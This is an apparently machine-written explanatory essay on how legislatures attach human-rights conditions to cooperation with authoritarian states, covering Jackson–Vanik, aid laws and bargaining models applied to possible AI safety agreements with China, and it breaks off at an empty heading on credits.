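# Human-Rights Conditions on Cooperation with Authoritarian States: Legislatures from Jackson–Vanik to AI Safety Talks

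## What a human-rights condition is and how legislatures impose one

A human-rights condition is a legal rule under which a foreign government gets a benefit, or escapes a penalty, only if it meets a stated standard for how it treats people. The benefit might be low tariffs, aid, weapons or scientific cooperation. The US Congress has written many of these rules, starting in earnest in the 1970s, when some members thought that presidents had grown too comfortable with friendly dictatorships. A House subcommittee complained in March 1974 that American policy had ended up "embracing governments which practice torture", according to *Democracy and Human Rights in U.S. Foreign Policy* (2025), a survey by the nonpartisan Congressional Research Service.

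Legislatures may also use such laws to set conditions on AI safety agreements. American and Chinese officials discussed AI risks in 2026, and Congress has already legislated against China's government over forced labour in Xinjiang and the loss of freedoms in Hong Kong. It is unclear whether democratic publics and their legislators will insist on rights conditions in AI safety agreements with authoritarian states. Whether such conditions would help those agreements or cause them to fail is a separate question, because voters could demand a condition that prevents a deal or be indifferent to one that would have worked.

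### Linkage, penalties and parallel tracks

Linkage means making agreement on one issue depend on a concession on another. The State Department's historians treat it as a main theme of Richard Nixon's first-term foreign policy, which tied progress with the Soviet Union on one issue to progress on others. Nixon made these links himself and could drop them when they stopped being useful. A rights condition limits a president's freedom to do that because the link is written into law.

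Governments press other states on human rights in roughly three ways. A legislature can withhold a benefit until rights improve, for instance by refusing low tariffs until people may emigrate. It can penalize abuses, for instance by freezing the bank accounts of the officials responsible. Or diplomats can run a parallel track, raising the cases of political prisoners while also negotiating over missiles, with neither set of talks depending on the other. The missile talks can then continue even if the talks about prisoners fail, but the other government also loses nothing in the missile talks by keeping the prisoners locked up.

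The line between withholding a benefit and imposing a penalty is blurry because it depends on the baseline. A country that has had low tariffs for ten years, renewable each summer, will experience non-renewal as a punishment whatever the statute calls it. The European Union openly uses both forms, writing clauses that let it withdraw privileges after violations and offering extra trade preferences to countries that comply with human-rights norms. In *A Typology of Political Conditionality Beyond Aid*, Koch (2015) argued that such conditions had spread from aid into trade, security and foreign policy, and that researchers knew very little about how the different instruments interact. That gap matters for China because it faces several of these instruments at once.

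### The parts of a rights condition

An invented statute is the easiest way to see the working parts. Suppose Congress passed this about a fictional country called Norland:

> (a) No federal agency may spend money on joint AI safety testing with the government of Norland unless the President certifies to Congress that Norland has freed everyone it holds for peaceful speech.
>
> (b) The President may waive subsection (a) for up to twelve months by reporting to Congress that the national interest requires it.
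>
> (c) A certification lapses each June 30 unless the President renews it. Congress may overturn a renewal by joint resolution.
>
> (d) This section stays in force until Congress repeals it.

The benefit at stake is the joint testing. The statute binds only American agencies, so Norland breaks no American law by keeping its prisoners. It loses the tests, which it may not value much. Testing differs from a tariff cut because the United States presumably wants it for its own safety. The same is true of any risk agreement, meaning an agreement limited to reducing a danger that both sides face, such as an arms-control treaty or a channel for reporting AI incidents. If the United States withholds such an agreement, both sides lose something.

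The standard for Norland is the release of people it jailed for peaceful speech. Outsiders with a list of names could check this fairly well, though Norland will presumably insist that some people on the list are terrorists. Broader standards are harder to apply. Donald Fraser, a congressman in the 1970s, later said that because every country violates some human-rights norm, he and his colleagues concentrated on abuses that nearly everyone condemns, such as torture and summary execution (the Congressional Research Service quotes his account).

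The president must then decide whether to certify that Norland has met the standard, and may well have wanted the testing in the first place. Certification is the executive's formal statement to the legislature that a condition has been met. In September 1996, for example, Congress cut off nearly all direct aid to Burma's government until the president certified "measurable and substantial progress" on human rights and democracy. Barack Obama did so in December 2016, ending the restriction after twenty years. After Burma's army seized power in February 2021, Washington set up a new sanctions programme by executive order. The administration's priorities also matter. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Democracy and Human Rights Promotion in the Trump Administration's Foreign Policy*, the second Trump administration appears to have put less weight on human rights abroad than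 other administrations since the Cold War.

Subsection (b) is the waiver, which lets the president set the condition aside, usually for a limited time. How much the condition constrains the president depends largely on the test for waiving it. Congress chose a low bar, "national interest," for its restrictions on aid to governments that tolerate human trafficking. The Jackson–Vanik amendment of 1974, which ties the tariff status of communist and formerly communist countries to their citizens' freedom to emigrate, has a stricter test. The president must find that the waiver itself would promote emigration. Without a waiver, the president cannot set the condition aside when circumstances change, but a very easy waiver can reduce the condition to a yearly reporting requirement.

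The June 30 date in subsection (c) requires a new decision every year and gives critics of Norland a yearly chance to challenge it, though they would usually lose. A joint resolution goes to the president for signature, so overturning the president's own certification would normally take two-thirds of both houses to override a veto. Congress sets a review date for many real conditions more crudely, by attaching them to a yearly spending bill, so they generally lapse with that year's money unless Congress writes them in again.

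Subsection (d) sets out how the condition ends, and it may be the part Norland's negotiators should read first. Norland's condition ends only when Congress acts, which Congress may neglect to do, whereas Burma's restriction ended with a president's signature. The Congressional Research Service's *The Jackson-Vanik Amendment and Permanent Normal Trade Relations* (2023) lists eight countries still under that amendment in December 2023, including Kazakhstan and Uzbekistan, which successive administrations had certified as compliant since 1997. That record gives a government some reason to doubt that meeting an American standard will free it from the law.

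### The levers a legislature holds

The Norland statute works through a ban on spending. Congress has other levers, and some are much heavier.

Low tariffs are one benefit that a legislature can make conditional on human rights. The United States gives nearly all countries its ordinary low rates, a status known in American law as normal trade relations since 1998 and as most-favoured-nation status before that. Countries under Jackson–Vanik can get those rates only if their status is reviewed every year. Congress must pass a law to give a country permanent normal trade relations, which provides the same rates without the review.

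Three sets of laws govern aid and arms sales to all countries. Section 116 of the Foreign Assistance Act, a 1970s provision known as the Harkin amendment, bars development aid to any government that engages in "a consistent pattern of gross violations" of human rights, unless the aid directly benefits needy people. Section 502B, from the same decade, applies that test to military aid and arms sales, with an exception if the president certifies that "extraordinary circumstances" warrant the help. The Leahy laws, which grew out of spending provisions that Senator Patrick Leahy sponsored in the 1990s, bar assistance to individual military or police units when the U.S. government has credible information that they committed a gross violation.

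The two older laws have constrained administrations less than their wording suggests. Administrations have reportedly read "consistent pattern" narrowly. Stephen Cohen, a former State Department human-rights official and a critic of this reading, gave Congress an example in 1983. If a government that tortured and executed 400 political prisoners a year reduced the number to 300, he said, the executive would call this a positive step and no longer consider the pattern consistent. The law does not require the executive to publish a list of the governments that fail the test. Section 502B lets either chamber, or a single foreign-affairs committee, demand a statement on a given country, and security aid stops if the State Department does not answer within 30 days. The House committee used this power in 1976 for six countries, including Argentina and Iran, but by January 2025 neither chamber had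 passed a resolution to invoke it.

The Leahy laws leave less room for waivers. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Global Human Rights*, the Defense Department's version has a waiver for extraordinary circumstances and the State Department's has none. But the executive branch interprets "assistance" as help funded by American taxpayers, so the laws mostly don't apply to governments that buy weapons with their own money.

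Congress can also write conditions for one country at a time, as it did for Burma. This gives members more control but invites charges of bias. Fraser complained in 1979 that conservatives cut aid to left-wing governments while liberals cut aid to right-wing ones. Individual members sometimes act without legislation by placing an informal "hold" on a proposed sale or grant, as Leahy did in 2022 with $75 million for Egypt.

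Sanctions can apply to people as well as states. Targeted sanctions are asset freezes and visa bans on named people or bodies, and the Magnitsky laws of 2012 and 2016 are the best-known American examples. Import bans fall between these two types. Under a 2021 law, for example, US customs officers presume that goods from Xinjiang involve forced labour unless the importer shows otherwise.

One spending ban bears on AI fairly directly, because it covers the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, which advises the president on technology. The U.S. Congress's *Public Law 119-74* (2026), which funded that office and NASA for the fiscal year to September 30, 2026, barred both from using the money for any bilateral work with China that Congress had not specifically authorised. The bill's text, in the *Congressional Record* (2026), allows an exception if the office or NASA consults the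 FBI and then certifies that the activity carries no risk of passing sensitive technology or data to China. It must also certify that the activity will not involve knowing contact with officials whom the United States has determined to be directly involved in human-rights violations. Congress's appropriations committees must receive the certification, with the agenda and the main participants, at least 30 days before the activity. This is an odd rights condition, because China can satisfy the human-rights half of it by sending different people, without freeing anyone or changing any practice.

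### Which agreements come to a vote

The remaining way for a legislature to impose a condition is through a consent vote, without which an international agreement cannot take effect. The European Parliament holds such a vote over many EU agreements. In the United States, whether an agreement needs a consent vote depends on its legal form, which the executive largely chooses.

| Form | Vote in Congress | Where a rights condition could go |
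|---|---|---|
| Treaty | Two-thirds of the Senate | The Senate's resolution of consent |
| Congressional-executive agreement | Ordinary legislation in both houses | The statute that authorises or approves it |
| Sole executive agreement, resting on the president's own powers | None | A separate statute |
| Non-binding instrument | None | A separate statute |

Legislators have the most control over treaties. The Senate can attach conditions to its consent, and the president cannot ratify the treaty without accepting them (Mulligan, *International Law and Agreements*, 2023). Conditions that change what the United States owes under the treaty need the other side's agreement, while others bind only the president. For example, when the Senate approved Finland's and Sweden's entry into NATO, it required the president to certify certain matters to the Senate. A future Senate could probably require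 a similar certification about political prisoners.

Few American international agreements go to the Senate as treaties. By one estimate that Mulligan cites, more than 90% are executive agreements instead. Some of these, such as the North American Free Trade Agreement, pass through Congress as ordinary legislation, and members can write conditions into those bills as they would into any other. Congress's preference is only one of the State Department's eight criteria for choosing between a treaty and an executive agreement. Courts have mostly avoided ruling on that choice. When opponents of the North American deal argued that it should have been a treaty, a federal appeals court held that this was a political question and declined to decide it.

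Arms control is a partial exception. Under section 2573 of Title 22 of the U.S. Code, no action taken under any act may oblige the United States to limit its armed forces or armaments "in a militarily significant manner" except through a treaty or further legislation. A binding cap on autonomous weapons would plausibly fall under that rule, while a cap on training civilian AI models plausibly would not, though the wording leaves room for argument. Congress can also protect its vote by cutting off money. For example, the 2026 spending act bars the agencies it funds from implementing the Arms Trade Treaty until the Senate approves it.

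Legislators have the least leverage over non-binding instruments, which are political commitments with no force in international law. Such commitments can still be important, as with the Helsinki Accords of 1975, which 35 countries signed and which contained provisions on human rights. The executive claims the power to make these commitments without Congress, and in January 2015 Obama's press secretary said that the law required no congressional vote on them. Congress responded that year with a statute requiring the president to report any commitment from the Iran nuclear negotiations, binding or not, so that members could quickly vote on whether to disapprove. Congress can therefore give itself a vote on a non-binding commitment, but only by passing a law, which requires the president's signature or a veto override.

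Since September 2023 the State Department has also had to send congressional leaders a monthly list of non-binding instruments that could significantly affect foreign policy. The list need not include instruments made under the authorities of the Defense Department, the armed forces or the intelligence agencies. If the Pentagon set up a non-binding AI incident channel with China's military under its own authorities, members of Congress would have no vote to attach a condition to, and the channel might never appear on the list.

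## Bargaining theory: when an added demand helps a deal and when it sinks it

Every rights condition adds an issue to a negotiation. Two governments that could have agreed on tariffs alone must also agree on emigration, and two that are discussing AI testing must also agree on prisoners. Economists and political scientists have argued since the 1970s about when an extra issue makes agreement more likely.

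In the hopeful version of the theory, linking issues is a kind of trade. Suppose one country would lose 2 by opening its fishing grounds and its neighbour would gain 5. The neighbour would lose 2 by cutting a tariff and the first country would gain 5. Neither will concede alone, but if both do, each gains 3. Tollison and Willett (1979), in *An economic theory of mutually advantageous issue linkages in international negotiations*, argued that linkage could help countries complete more deals of this kind. But they thought most of the well-publicised proposals were motivated by a powerful country's wish to extend its leverage on one issue to others.

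Sebenius (1983), in *Negotiation arithmetic*, also covered cases where adding an issue does harm. An added issue can create or enlarge the zone of possible agreement, the set of terms that both sides prefer to no deal. It can also let one side use its power for a one-sided gain, or shrink the zone to nothing. Extra issues take time and information to negotiate, a drawback that both of these early papers stressed, according to Carraro and Marchiori (2004), in *Endogenous Strategic Issue Linkage in International Negotiations*.

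The best statistical evidence that linkage helps comes from military alliances. Poast (2012), in *Does Issue Linkage Work?*, combined a database of alliance treaties with new data on failed alliance negotiations, collected from published diplomatic histories. He needed the failures to test whether offers of linkage made success more likely. He then matched negotiations that included an offer of trade cooperation with similar negotiations that did not. Between 1860 and 1945, a trade offer raised the probability of agreement by 36 percentage points. His dissertation, *Issue Linkage and International Cooperation*, gives the same figure.

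That number is less certain than it looks. Historians may have left some offers out of their accounts of failed talks, and when Poast allowed for this, the largest effect consistent with the data was 23 points. His full dataset has 308 negotiations from 1815 to 1945, of which 127 failed, but only 12 included a trade offer. When he later applied the method to 1815–1859, trade offers seemed to *reduce* the chance of agreement by 51 points. He warned that the sample was small and suggested that governments before 1860 saw less value in trade agreements.

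A bigger problem in applying Poast's results to rights conditions is that most of the trade offers he studied are sweeteners, whereas a rights condition usually demands something extra in return for a benefit already offered. One of his failed cases does resemble a condition. In 1816 Britain would help Spain suppress its colonial rebellions only if Spain opened the colonies to trade, and Spain refused. Poast's results support the fish-for-tariffs theory fairly well but provide little evidence about added demands.

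### A worked example

Suppose a safety agreement is worth 10 to state A and 6 to state B, and no agreement is worth 0 to both. A would also like B to release some political prisoners, which A values at 3. The release would leave B worse off by an amount only B knows. A believes this amount is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 12. A makes one offer, which B accepts or rejects.

If A offers the safety agreement alone, B gains 6 by signing, so it signs and A gets 10. If A also demands that B release the prisoners, B signs only when it would lose less than 6 by releasing them, which is half the time. A gets 13 when B signs and nothing when B refuses, for an average of 6.5, which is less than the 10 it would get from the safety agreement alone.

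All the outcomes Sebenius described can occur, depending on how much B loses from the prisoner release. If B loses less than 3, A gains more than B loses and could in principle compensate B, leaving both better off. Between 3 and 6, B still signs but loses more from the release than A gains, so A is just using its leverage. Above 6, no linked deal is acceptable to both sides, and the safety agreement fails along with the release.

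More generally, let *S* be the value of the agreement to A, *R* the value of the rights concession to A, and *p* the chance that B accepts the linked deal. Linking is better for A when *p* × (*S* + *R*) is greater than *S*, which means *p* must be greater than *S* / (*S* + *R*). Here the threshold is 10/13, so A should link only if B is at least 77% likely to accept. The table changes only *S*.

| Value of the agreement to A | A's result without linkage | A's average result with linkage | Chance of acceptance at which linking breaks even |
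|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 25% |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 50% |
| 10 | 10 | 6.5 | 77% |
| 30 | 30 | 16.5 | 91% |

So linkage is a good bet only when A doesn't much need the agreement. Caring more about the prisoners may not make linkage worthwhile. If A valued their release at 6 instead of 3, linking would yield 8 on average, still less than 10.

The size of the demand also matters. Suppose A asks B to release half as many prisoners, which halves both B's loss and A's gain from the release. B now loses at most 6 from the release, so it always accepts, and A gets 11.5, more than under either of the original options. A modest demand can therefore help even when a larger one of the same kind would sink the deal, but A has to know roughly how large a loss B will accept.

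### Ratification at home

Besides wanting more from the agreement, A's legislature may be able to block it. *Diplomacy and domestic politics* (Putnam, 1988) describes negotiators as playing two games at once, one with the foreign government and one with the people at home whose approval they need. Putnam called the set of agreements that would win that approval a "win-set". A deal is possible only if the two sides' win-sets overlap. He defined ratification as any decision needed to endorse or carry out the agreement, so refusing to fund an AI incident channel would count as refusing to ratify it, even if Congress never voted on the channel itself.

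Suppose A's legislature would approve the linked deal with probability 0.9. A's average from linking falls to 13 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 5.85. If the legislature would approve the unlinked deal with probability *q*, leaving the prisoners out yields an average of 10 × *q*. Linking is better only if *q* is below 0.585, so the condition would have to raise the chance of approval by more than 31.5 points to make up for its effect on B.

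If B must release the prisoners *before* the vote, it risks releasing them for an agreement that A's legislature then rejects. The agreement is now worth only 5.4 to B on average, so B accepts 45% of the time, and linking is better for A only if *q* is below 0.54. Putnam describes a historical case in which US negotiators in the Kennedy Round of trade talks agreed to abolish an American customs rule, but Congress refused. He called this "involuntary defection" because the negotiators could not keep their promise.

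The unlinked deal's chances could certainly be below 58.5% if it is a treaty that needs a two-thirds vote in the Senate. That seems much less likely for a non-binding instrument that never comes to a vote, and then the ratification argument for linkage mostly disappears.

Linkage has sometimes helped governments get a policy past opposition at home. At the Bonn summit of 1978, Jimmy Carter promised to free domestic oil prices, which Congress had resisted, while West Germany and Japan promised to stimulate their economies. Putnam thinks each government had a faction that already wanted the policy but could not have won without the international deal. In *International Institutions and Issue Linkage*, Davis (2004) similarly argued that broadening the stakes of a farm trade negotiation can counteract domestic resistance to opening markets. A release of prisoners might win over some senators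 in the same way. But at Bonn each government got help with something some of its own people wanted, whereas under a rights condition B takes on the burden of solving A's political problem.

It is also easy to mistake a legislature's first choice for the least it would accept. The following example adapts one of Putnam's. In a legislature of 100, 45 members prefer the plain safety deal to no deal, but prefer no deal to a linked one that also covers the prisoners, perhaps because they think the linkage will cause trouble. Another 45 want the linked deal and would reject the plain one. The last 10 like the linked deal best but would accept either. In a vote between the two deals, the linked deal wins 55 to 45, so this legislature might well order its negotiators to insist on it. But the plain deal would also beat no deal by 55 to 45, so an instruction written in advance would have ruled out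 an agreement that the legislature was willing to approve.

### Why a safety agreement makes a weak threat

The worked example assumed that A would walk away if B refused, but B has reason to doubt this. After B rejects the linked deal, A can still offer the plain one, and A would rather have 10 than nothing. If B foresees this, it will refuse even when releasing the prisoners would lower its payoff by only 1, because it gets 6 by holding out and 5 by giving in. A then ends up with the plain agreement, and the prisoners stay in jail.

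Trade differs from safety work in who bears the loss. When A withholds a tariff cut, its own importers and shoppers pay somewhat more, but the main cost falls on B's exporters. A can hold out for a long time, if only to show that it means what it says. Withholding safety work, as the Norland statute does, also reduces A's own protection, and the greater the danger, the less believable it is that A will leave it in place because of the prisoners. In the table, a tariff cut probably belongs near the top row and an agreement that prevents a catastrophe near the bottom.

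This argument has limits. B also gives up safety if there is no agreement, and if B wants one much more than A does, A has real leverage. Each government also has a reason to hide how worried it is. By refusing to sign, A loses only the safety the agreement would have added, which is less if B would test its dangerous models carefully anyway. Some of A's legislators may also not believe in the danger at all. Putnam points out that people who think they would lose little without an agreement will accept fewer agreements. A legislator who thinks AI risk is exaggerated can therefore sincerely threaten to block a safety deal over human rights, because that legislator sees nothing to lose.

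B will also draw conclusions from what A proposes. James Morrow argued in 1992 that trying to link issues in a crisis may signal weakness as well as a willingness to compromise, which makes the compromise harder to reach. For example, if A offered to sell B advanced chips in return for an AI safety agreement, B might conclude that A was desperate and hold out for more chips. This risk is smaller with a rights demand, because A is asking for something rather than offering it. But A might still look weak later if it dropped the demand at the first refusal.

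*Multi-Dimensional Diplomacy* (Trager 2010) presents a model in which raising two issues makes a threat more believable. Two states disagree about two issues, and each knows privately how much it cares about each one. The state making the threat will fight, or on another reading of the model walk away from the talks, over any issue it cares about a lot. In Trager's numerical example, the target initially believes there is a 36% chance that it must concede both issues to avoid a conflict. If the other state announces that both matter, that estimate rises to 69%, and the target concedes both 64% of the time. The announcement does not directly affect either state's payoffs, but it is informative because a state that cared about only one issue would do better to name that one and be sure of getting it.

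For this to work in a safety negotiation, B must think it quite possible that A would sacrifice the safety agreement for the prisoners. If B is confident that A wouldn't, A's saying that both issues matter won't move B much. Trager's result is therefore more encouraging for trade conditions than for risk agreements, unless A can make walking away believable.

### Tying the negotiator's hands

Legislation is the obvious way to do that. If a statute forbids A's president to sign a safety agreement until B releases the prisoners, the president cannot offer the plain deal after B refuses. Thomas Schelling, whom Putnam quotes, wrote in 1960, "The power of a negotiator often rests on a manifest inability to make concessions". One of his examples was an American executive whose position is fixed by law and visible to the other side. In the talks over the Panama Canal, the US Secretary of State repeatedly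 warned the Panamanians that the treaty had to satisfy at least 67 senators.

In the worked example, the law changes B's behavior as its supporters would want. Without it, B refuses the demand because it expects A to give way. With it, B knows that refusing means no agreement, and it releases the prisoners half the time. But A's average result falls from 10 to 6.5. The law makes A's threat credible, but A must then carry it out whenever the release would be too damaging for B to accept. If the agreement were a tariff cut worth 1 to A, the same law would raise A's average from 1 to 2.

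A waiver softens both effects. Suppose B believes that, if it refuses, there is a 50% chance that the president will waive the condition and sign the plain agreement anyway. Refusing is now worth 3 to B on average, so B releases the prisoners only if doing so lowers its payoff by less than 3, which happens a quarter of the time. If B's belief is right, A averages 7. The waiver saves some safety agreements but halves the number of prisoner releases. Congress makes roughly this choice when it decides between an easy waiver test like "national interest" and a strict one like Jackson–Vanik's.

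How much hand-tying contributes is unsettled even in military crises. Post and Sechser, in *Hand-Tying through Military Signals in Crisis Bargaining*, describe a disagreement over whether visible mobilisations strengthen a threat by committing the leader politically or by shifting the military balance. A statute does not shift the military balance, so the case for it depends on the political commitment alone.

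### The case against a legislated demand

Schelling himself warned that a negotiator who takes an immovable position may demand more than the other side can concede. Putnam represents the deals each side would accept as overlapping ranges on a line. As one side's range shrinks, the terms shift in its favour, but if it shrinks too far, the ranges no longer overlap and no deal is possible. A negotiator who sees this coming can settle for the release of half the prisoners, a private promise, or releases spread over two years. But a negotiator bound by a statute has to go back to the legislature, where the members who wrote the condition may see any change as surrender.

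Publicity makes it harder to give in. Suppose that B's leaders lose 3 in face by yielding to a published American law, on top of whatever they lose by conceding on the prisoners. B now accepts only if it loses less than 3 on the prisoners. The chance of acceptance falls from a half to a quarter, and A's average falls from 6.5 to 3.25. Trager cites work by Kurizaki showing that states sometimes make threats privately to avoid arousing the public in the country they are threatening. A legislature can hardly do this, since its laws and most of its debates are public. The Soviet government's rejection of Congress's trade terms in January 1975 is the usual example of what can follow.

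At Bonn, Germans who wanted their government to spend more welcomed the pressure from abroad. Putnam thought foreign pressure was more likely to backfire when the public in the target country sees the foreign government as an adversary. He expected backlash to be fairly rare in practice, because governments stop pressing in public once they see that it does harm. That reason is weaker when the pressure comes from a statute, which stays in force until someone repeals it.

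An added demand may also conflict with the purpose of the talks. *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining* (Yoder 2026) distinguishes reassurance, in which states try to show that their goals are compatible, from coercive bargaining, a contest over whose demands prevail. Talks on reducing a shared danger need much reassurance, for instance that an incident channel is not a way to gather intelligence. B may find that reassurance harder to believe when it comes with a demand about B's prisons.

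If B does sign, the link can remain in force. A condition with a yearly review, like the Norland statute's, obliges A to suspend the safety work if B starts arresting people again. *Issue Linkage, Delegation, and International Policy Cooperation* describes the advantage of this as putting slack enforcement power to use. If losing the safety agreement would hurt B by 6 and cheating on it would gain B only 2, the remaining 4 units of deterrence could discourage new arrests. But Lohmann's *Linkage Politics* shows how, when punishments are linked, a breach in one relationship may trigger a breakdown in another. With a risk agreement, A would be suspending a safety measure that was working.

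### What the two accounts predict

If the hand-tying argument is right, governments should concede more to a condition written in law than to the same request from a diplomat, and more when the waiver is strict. Their concessions should cluster just before votes and renewal dates. A list of penalties imposed would miss some of the best evidence, because a threat that works never has to be carried out.

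If the critics are right, authoritarian governments should concede most while a demand is private or a bill is pending, and stop or reverse their concessions once the law is public. Vague or sweeping demands should do worse than short lists of names. Presidents should be able to get about as much through separate talks as Congress gets through a law, because the other government can release prisoners there without appearing to obey Congress. A single refusal proves little, because both accounts allow for some. The timing of concessions is more informative, especially if the same government faced private requests first and a statute later.

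The credibility problem also implies that conditions should win fewer concessions in risk agreements than in trade or aid, and that presidents should be quicker to waive them or keep them out of the text. The ratification argument depends on what legislators do when a deal without a condition comes to a vote. If most of those who asked for the condition vote yes anyway, the deal was never in much danger and did not need the condition to pass, whatever voters say they want.

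## The Jackson–Vanik amendment and Soviet emigration, 1972–1991

Most arguments about rights conditions refer to the Jackson–Vanik amendment, and much of what both governments said about it in private is now public. Congress threatened the Soviet Union with the condition for two years before enacting it. The dates of Soviet concessions therefore give some idea of whether Moscow was responding to the law, the threat of it, or private requests from the White House.

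### A trade agreement and a tax on diplomas

In October 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a trade agreement. The Soviet Union would repay its wartime debts to the United States, and Soviet goods would get most-favoured-nation tariffs, which only Congress could grant. Congress had a new reason to refuse, because on 3 August Soviet visa offices had posted a list of charges for emigrants with university degrees.

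The education tax ranged from 4,500 to 12,000 rubles, according to the Wende Museum's *The Education Tax and the Jackson-Vanik Amendment*, a history by a former refusenik (a Soviet Jew whom the authorities would not let leave). A young engineer earned 100 to 120 rubles a month, so the tax equalled roughly three to ten years' pay. A higher degree added thousands more. The Soviet government said that people who left should pay back their free education. Nearly everyone emigrating at that time was Jewish or ethnically German, and American Jewish organisations saw the tax as an attack specifically on Jews.

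Henry Jackson, a Democratic senator from Washington State, presented his answer on 26 September to the National Conference on Soviet Jewry, which coordinated the main American Jewish groups. He proposed denying the Soviet Union trade benefits until it let people emigrate. Charles Vanik, an Ohio Democrat, led the effort in the House. Support in the Senate grew from 32 senators in early October to 76 or more by the following March. In the House, 144 members supported the proposal in January 1973. *Nixon Badly Misled on Soviet Suspension of Ransom Tax*, a report by the Jewish news agency JTA, put the number at 276 in April.

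Jerry Goodman, who ran the National Conference, later described the amendment's supporters as a mixed coalition. Some members of Congress had Jewish constituents, some sympathised with the emigrants, and others joined because they were anti-Soviet, as was the labour movement. The anti-Soviet supporters had nothing to lose if the condition caused the trade agreement to fail.

### The Politburo meeting of 20 March 1973

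Jackson formally introduced the amendment in the Senate on 16 March 1973. Four days later the Politburo, the Soviet Union's ruling committee, discussed it. The minutes, which a Russian magazine published in 1996, show that Leonid Brezhnev, the party leader, was fairly exasperated because officials were still collecting the tax after he had told them to stop.

Yuri Andropov, the head of the KGB, took the blame for the delay. He said that two groups of 600 people had left without paying the tax, and that collection had stopped that Monday. Brezhnev read out figures showing that 912 of 28,816 Jewish emigrants had paid a total of 4.4 million rubles in 1972, and that 393 more had paid about 1.6 million in the first two months of 1973. "Why do we need this million?" he asked. The Politburo did not repeal the tax but stopped enforcing it. Brezhnev wanted officials told by word of mouth, since some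 of them "might blurt out that these are tactical steps".

Moscow was not giving up much. A KGB study prepared for the same meeting found that about 13% of those who left in 1972 had a college education, according to The Forward's *Declassified KGB Study Illuminates Early Years of Soviet Jewish Emigration*. The largest numbers came from places like Georgia and the Baltic republics, while few Jews in Moscow or Leningrad had applied to leave. Premier Alexei Kosygin said at the meeting that the country should not let out people it wanted to keep, and Brezhnev agreed that this included mid-level specialists as well as academicians.

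Still, the minutes are unusually direct evidence that a threat from a legislature worked. Brezhnev named Jackson and worried that the dispute would spoil his coming visit to Washington. But the minutes also make it hard to credit Congress alone. Brezhnev said that Henry Kissinger, then Nixon's national security adviser, had asked the Soviet ambassador to "help us out somehow" because Nixon could not get the trade bill through. Kissinger made this request privately, but its force depended on the public threat from Congress.

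Nixon thought the matter was settled. On 19 April, Kissinger read a Soviet message on emigration and the tax to a group of Jewish leaders, according to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*. Jackson would not drop the amendment. In JTA's *Jackson to Stand Firm on Amendment Despite Brezhnev*, he complained that people assumed "that the tax is the only problem". The Soviet government could resume collecting the tax at any time, and it was still refusing visas on other grounds.

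The Soviet government went on making small concessions. When Brezhnev came to Washington that June, he told senators that 738 applicants had been refused visas earlier in the year and that 258 of them had received visas just before his trip (JTA, *Brezhnev Keeps Nixon Waiting 90 Mins While Discussing Jewish Issue with Sens*). The House adopted the amendment that December by a vote usually reported as 319 to 80. The Senate did not vote for another year.

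### What the law requires

The amendment became section 402 of the Trade Act of 1974. It applies to countries with "nonmarket" economies, in practice communist ones, that did not have most-favoured-nation status when the act took effect. This exempted Poland and Yugoslavia, which already had that status.

A covered country fails the standard if it does any of these things:

- denies its citizens the right or opportunity to emigrate
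- charges more than a nominal tax on emigration or on the documents it requires
- charges a citizen more than a nominal amount because that person wants to leave

The last two were clearly written with the diploma tax in mind. The section does not mention Jews or require a specific number of emigrants. It also leaves out torture, censorship and political prisoners, so a government could meet its conditions while jailing critics who chose to stay.

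A country that fails the amendment's emigration standard loses low tariffs and access to American government credits and credit guarantees, and the president cannot conclude a commercial agreement with it. It can regain these benefits in two ways. The president can report to Congress that the country meets the standard, and must then update the report twice a year. Or the president can waive the condition, after reporting that the waiver will substantially promote free emigration and that the country has given assurances about its future practice. The first waiver authority lasted 18 months. After that, the president had to seek an extension every year, and Congress could refuse.

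### The letters of October 1974

The House bill had no waiver. Kissinger, by now also secretary of state, spent much of 1974 trying to get one, negotiating with Jackson and Moscow at the same time. In August he told the new president, Gerald Ford, in *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs* that Jackson's demands taken together went well beyond what the Soviets would tolerate. Jackson wanted an understanding on the number of emigrants, even if it stayed out of the formal letter, and Kissinger thought a private one could be useful.

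The result was an exchange of letters on 18 October, which Jackson's office published the same day. The texts are in the Office of Senator Henry M. Jackson's *Letters of Agreement on Trade and Emigration Amendment for Signature* (1974). Kissinger wrote that the administration had received assurances about Soviet practice:

1. The authorities would not punish people for applying to leave, for instance by having them fired.
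2. They would not put unreasonable obstacles in the way of applications.
3. They would handle applications in order of receipt and without discrimination.
4. They would treat hardship cases sympathetically.
5. The diploma tax would stay suspended.
6. Washington could raise complaints and would get a sympathetic response.

He added an assumption that emigration would rise from its 1973 level until it matched the number of applicants. He gave no figure.

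In his reply to Kissinger, Jackson wrote that he would treat 60,000 visas a year, nearly double the 1973 record, as "a minimum standard of initial compliance", and that he understood the president would use the same benchmark. He also wrote that people with access to secrets should be free to leave within three years, and that the authorities must not conscript applicants as a punishment. Kissinger had promised only that these understandings would be "among the considerations" when the president used the waiver.

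The arrangement depended on each party reading the letters in its own way, and it broke down within days of their publication. On 21 October the White House announced that the Soviet assurances contained no specific numbers. Sonnenfeldt (1974), in *Message From the Counselor of the Department of State*, reported a call from Richard Perle, Jackson's aide. Perle said Jackson had heard through American businessmen that the Soviets would have to repudiate the deal because of the references to numbers. If they did, Perle said, Jackson would publish a list of 120,000 known applicants to show that 60,000 was a minimum.

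Brezhnev was just as unhappy. The White House's *Kissinger/Brezhnev Talks in Moscow* (1974) records that on 24 October he held up a Soviet document listing about 14,000 people who wanted to leave and 1,815 pending applications. "Where am I to get those applicants?" he asked Kissinger. He also objected to getting tariff treatment for only 18 months, as a special favour, when the two governments had agreed on it without a time limit two and a half years earlier.

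Two days later the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, gave Kissinger a letter denying that his government had given any assurance of the kind described in the published letters. Kissinger did not release it. On 3 December he told the Senate Finance Committee that he was satisfied with the compromise, and the committee's chairman, Russell Long, later indicated through aides that he had thought the Soviets had agreed to it. The Senate adopted the amendment on 13 December by a vote usually given as 88 to 0. The Soviet news agency TASS published Gromyko's letter on 18 December. Congress still gave the bill final approval on 20 December, and Ford signed it on 3 January 1975.

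On 14 January the US government announced that Moscow had refused to trade on the terms of the new legislation and that the 1972 agreement would not enter into force. *Exchange of Letters Concerning Emigration from the U.S.S.R* (1975) quotes the statement.

### The limit on credits

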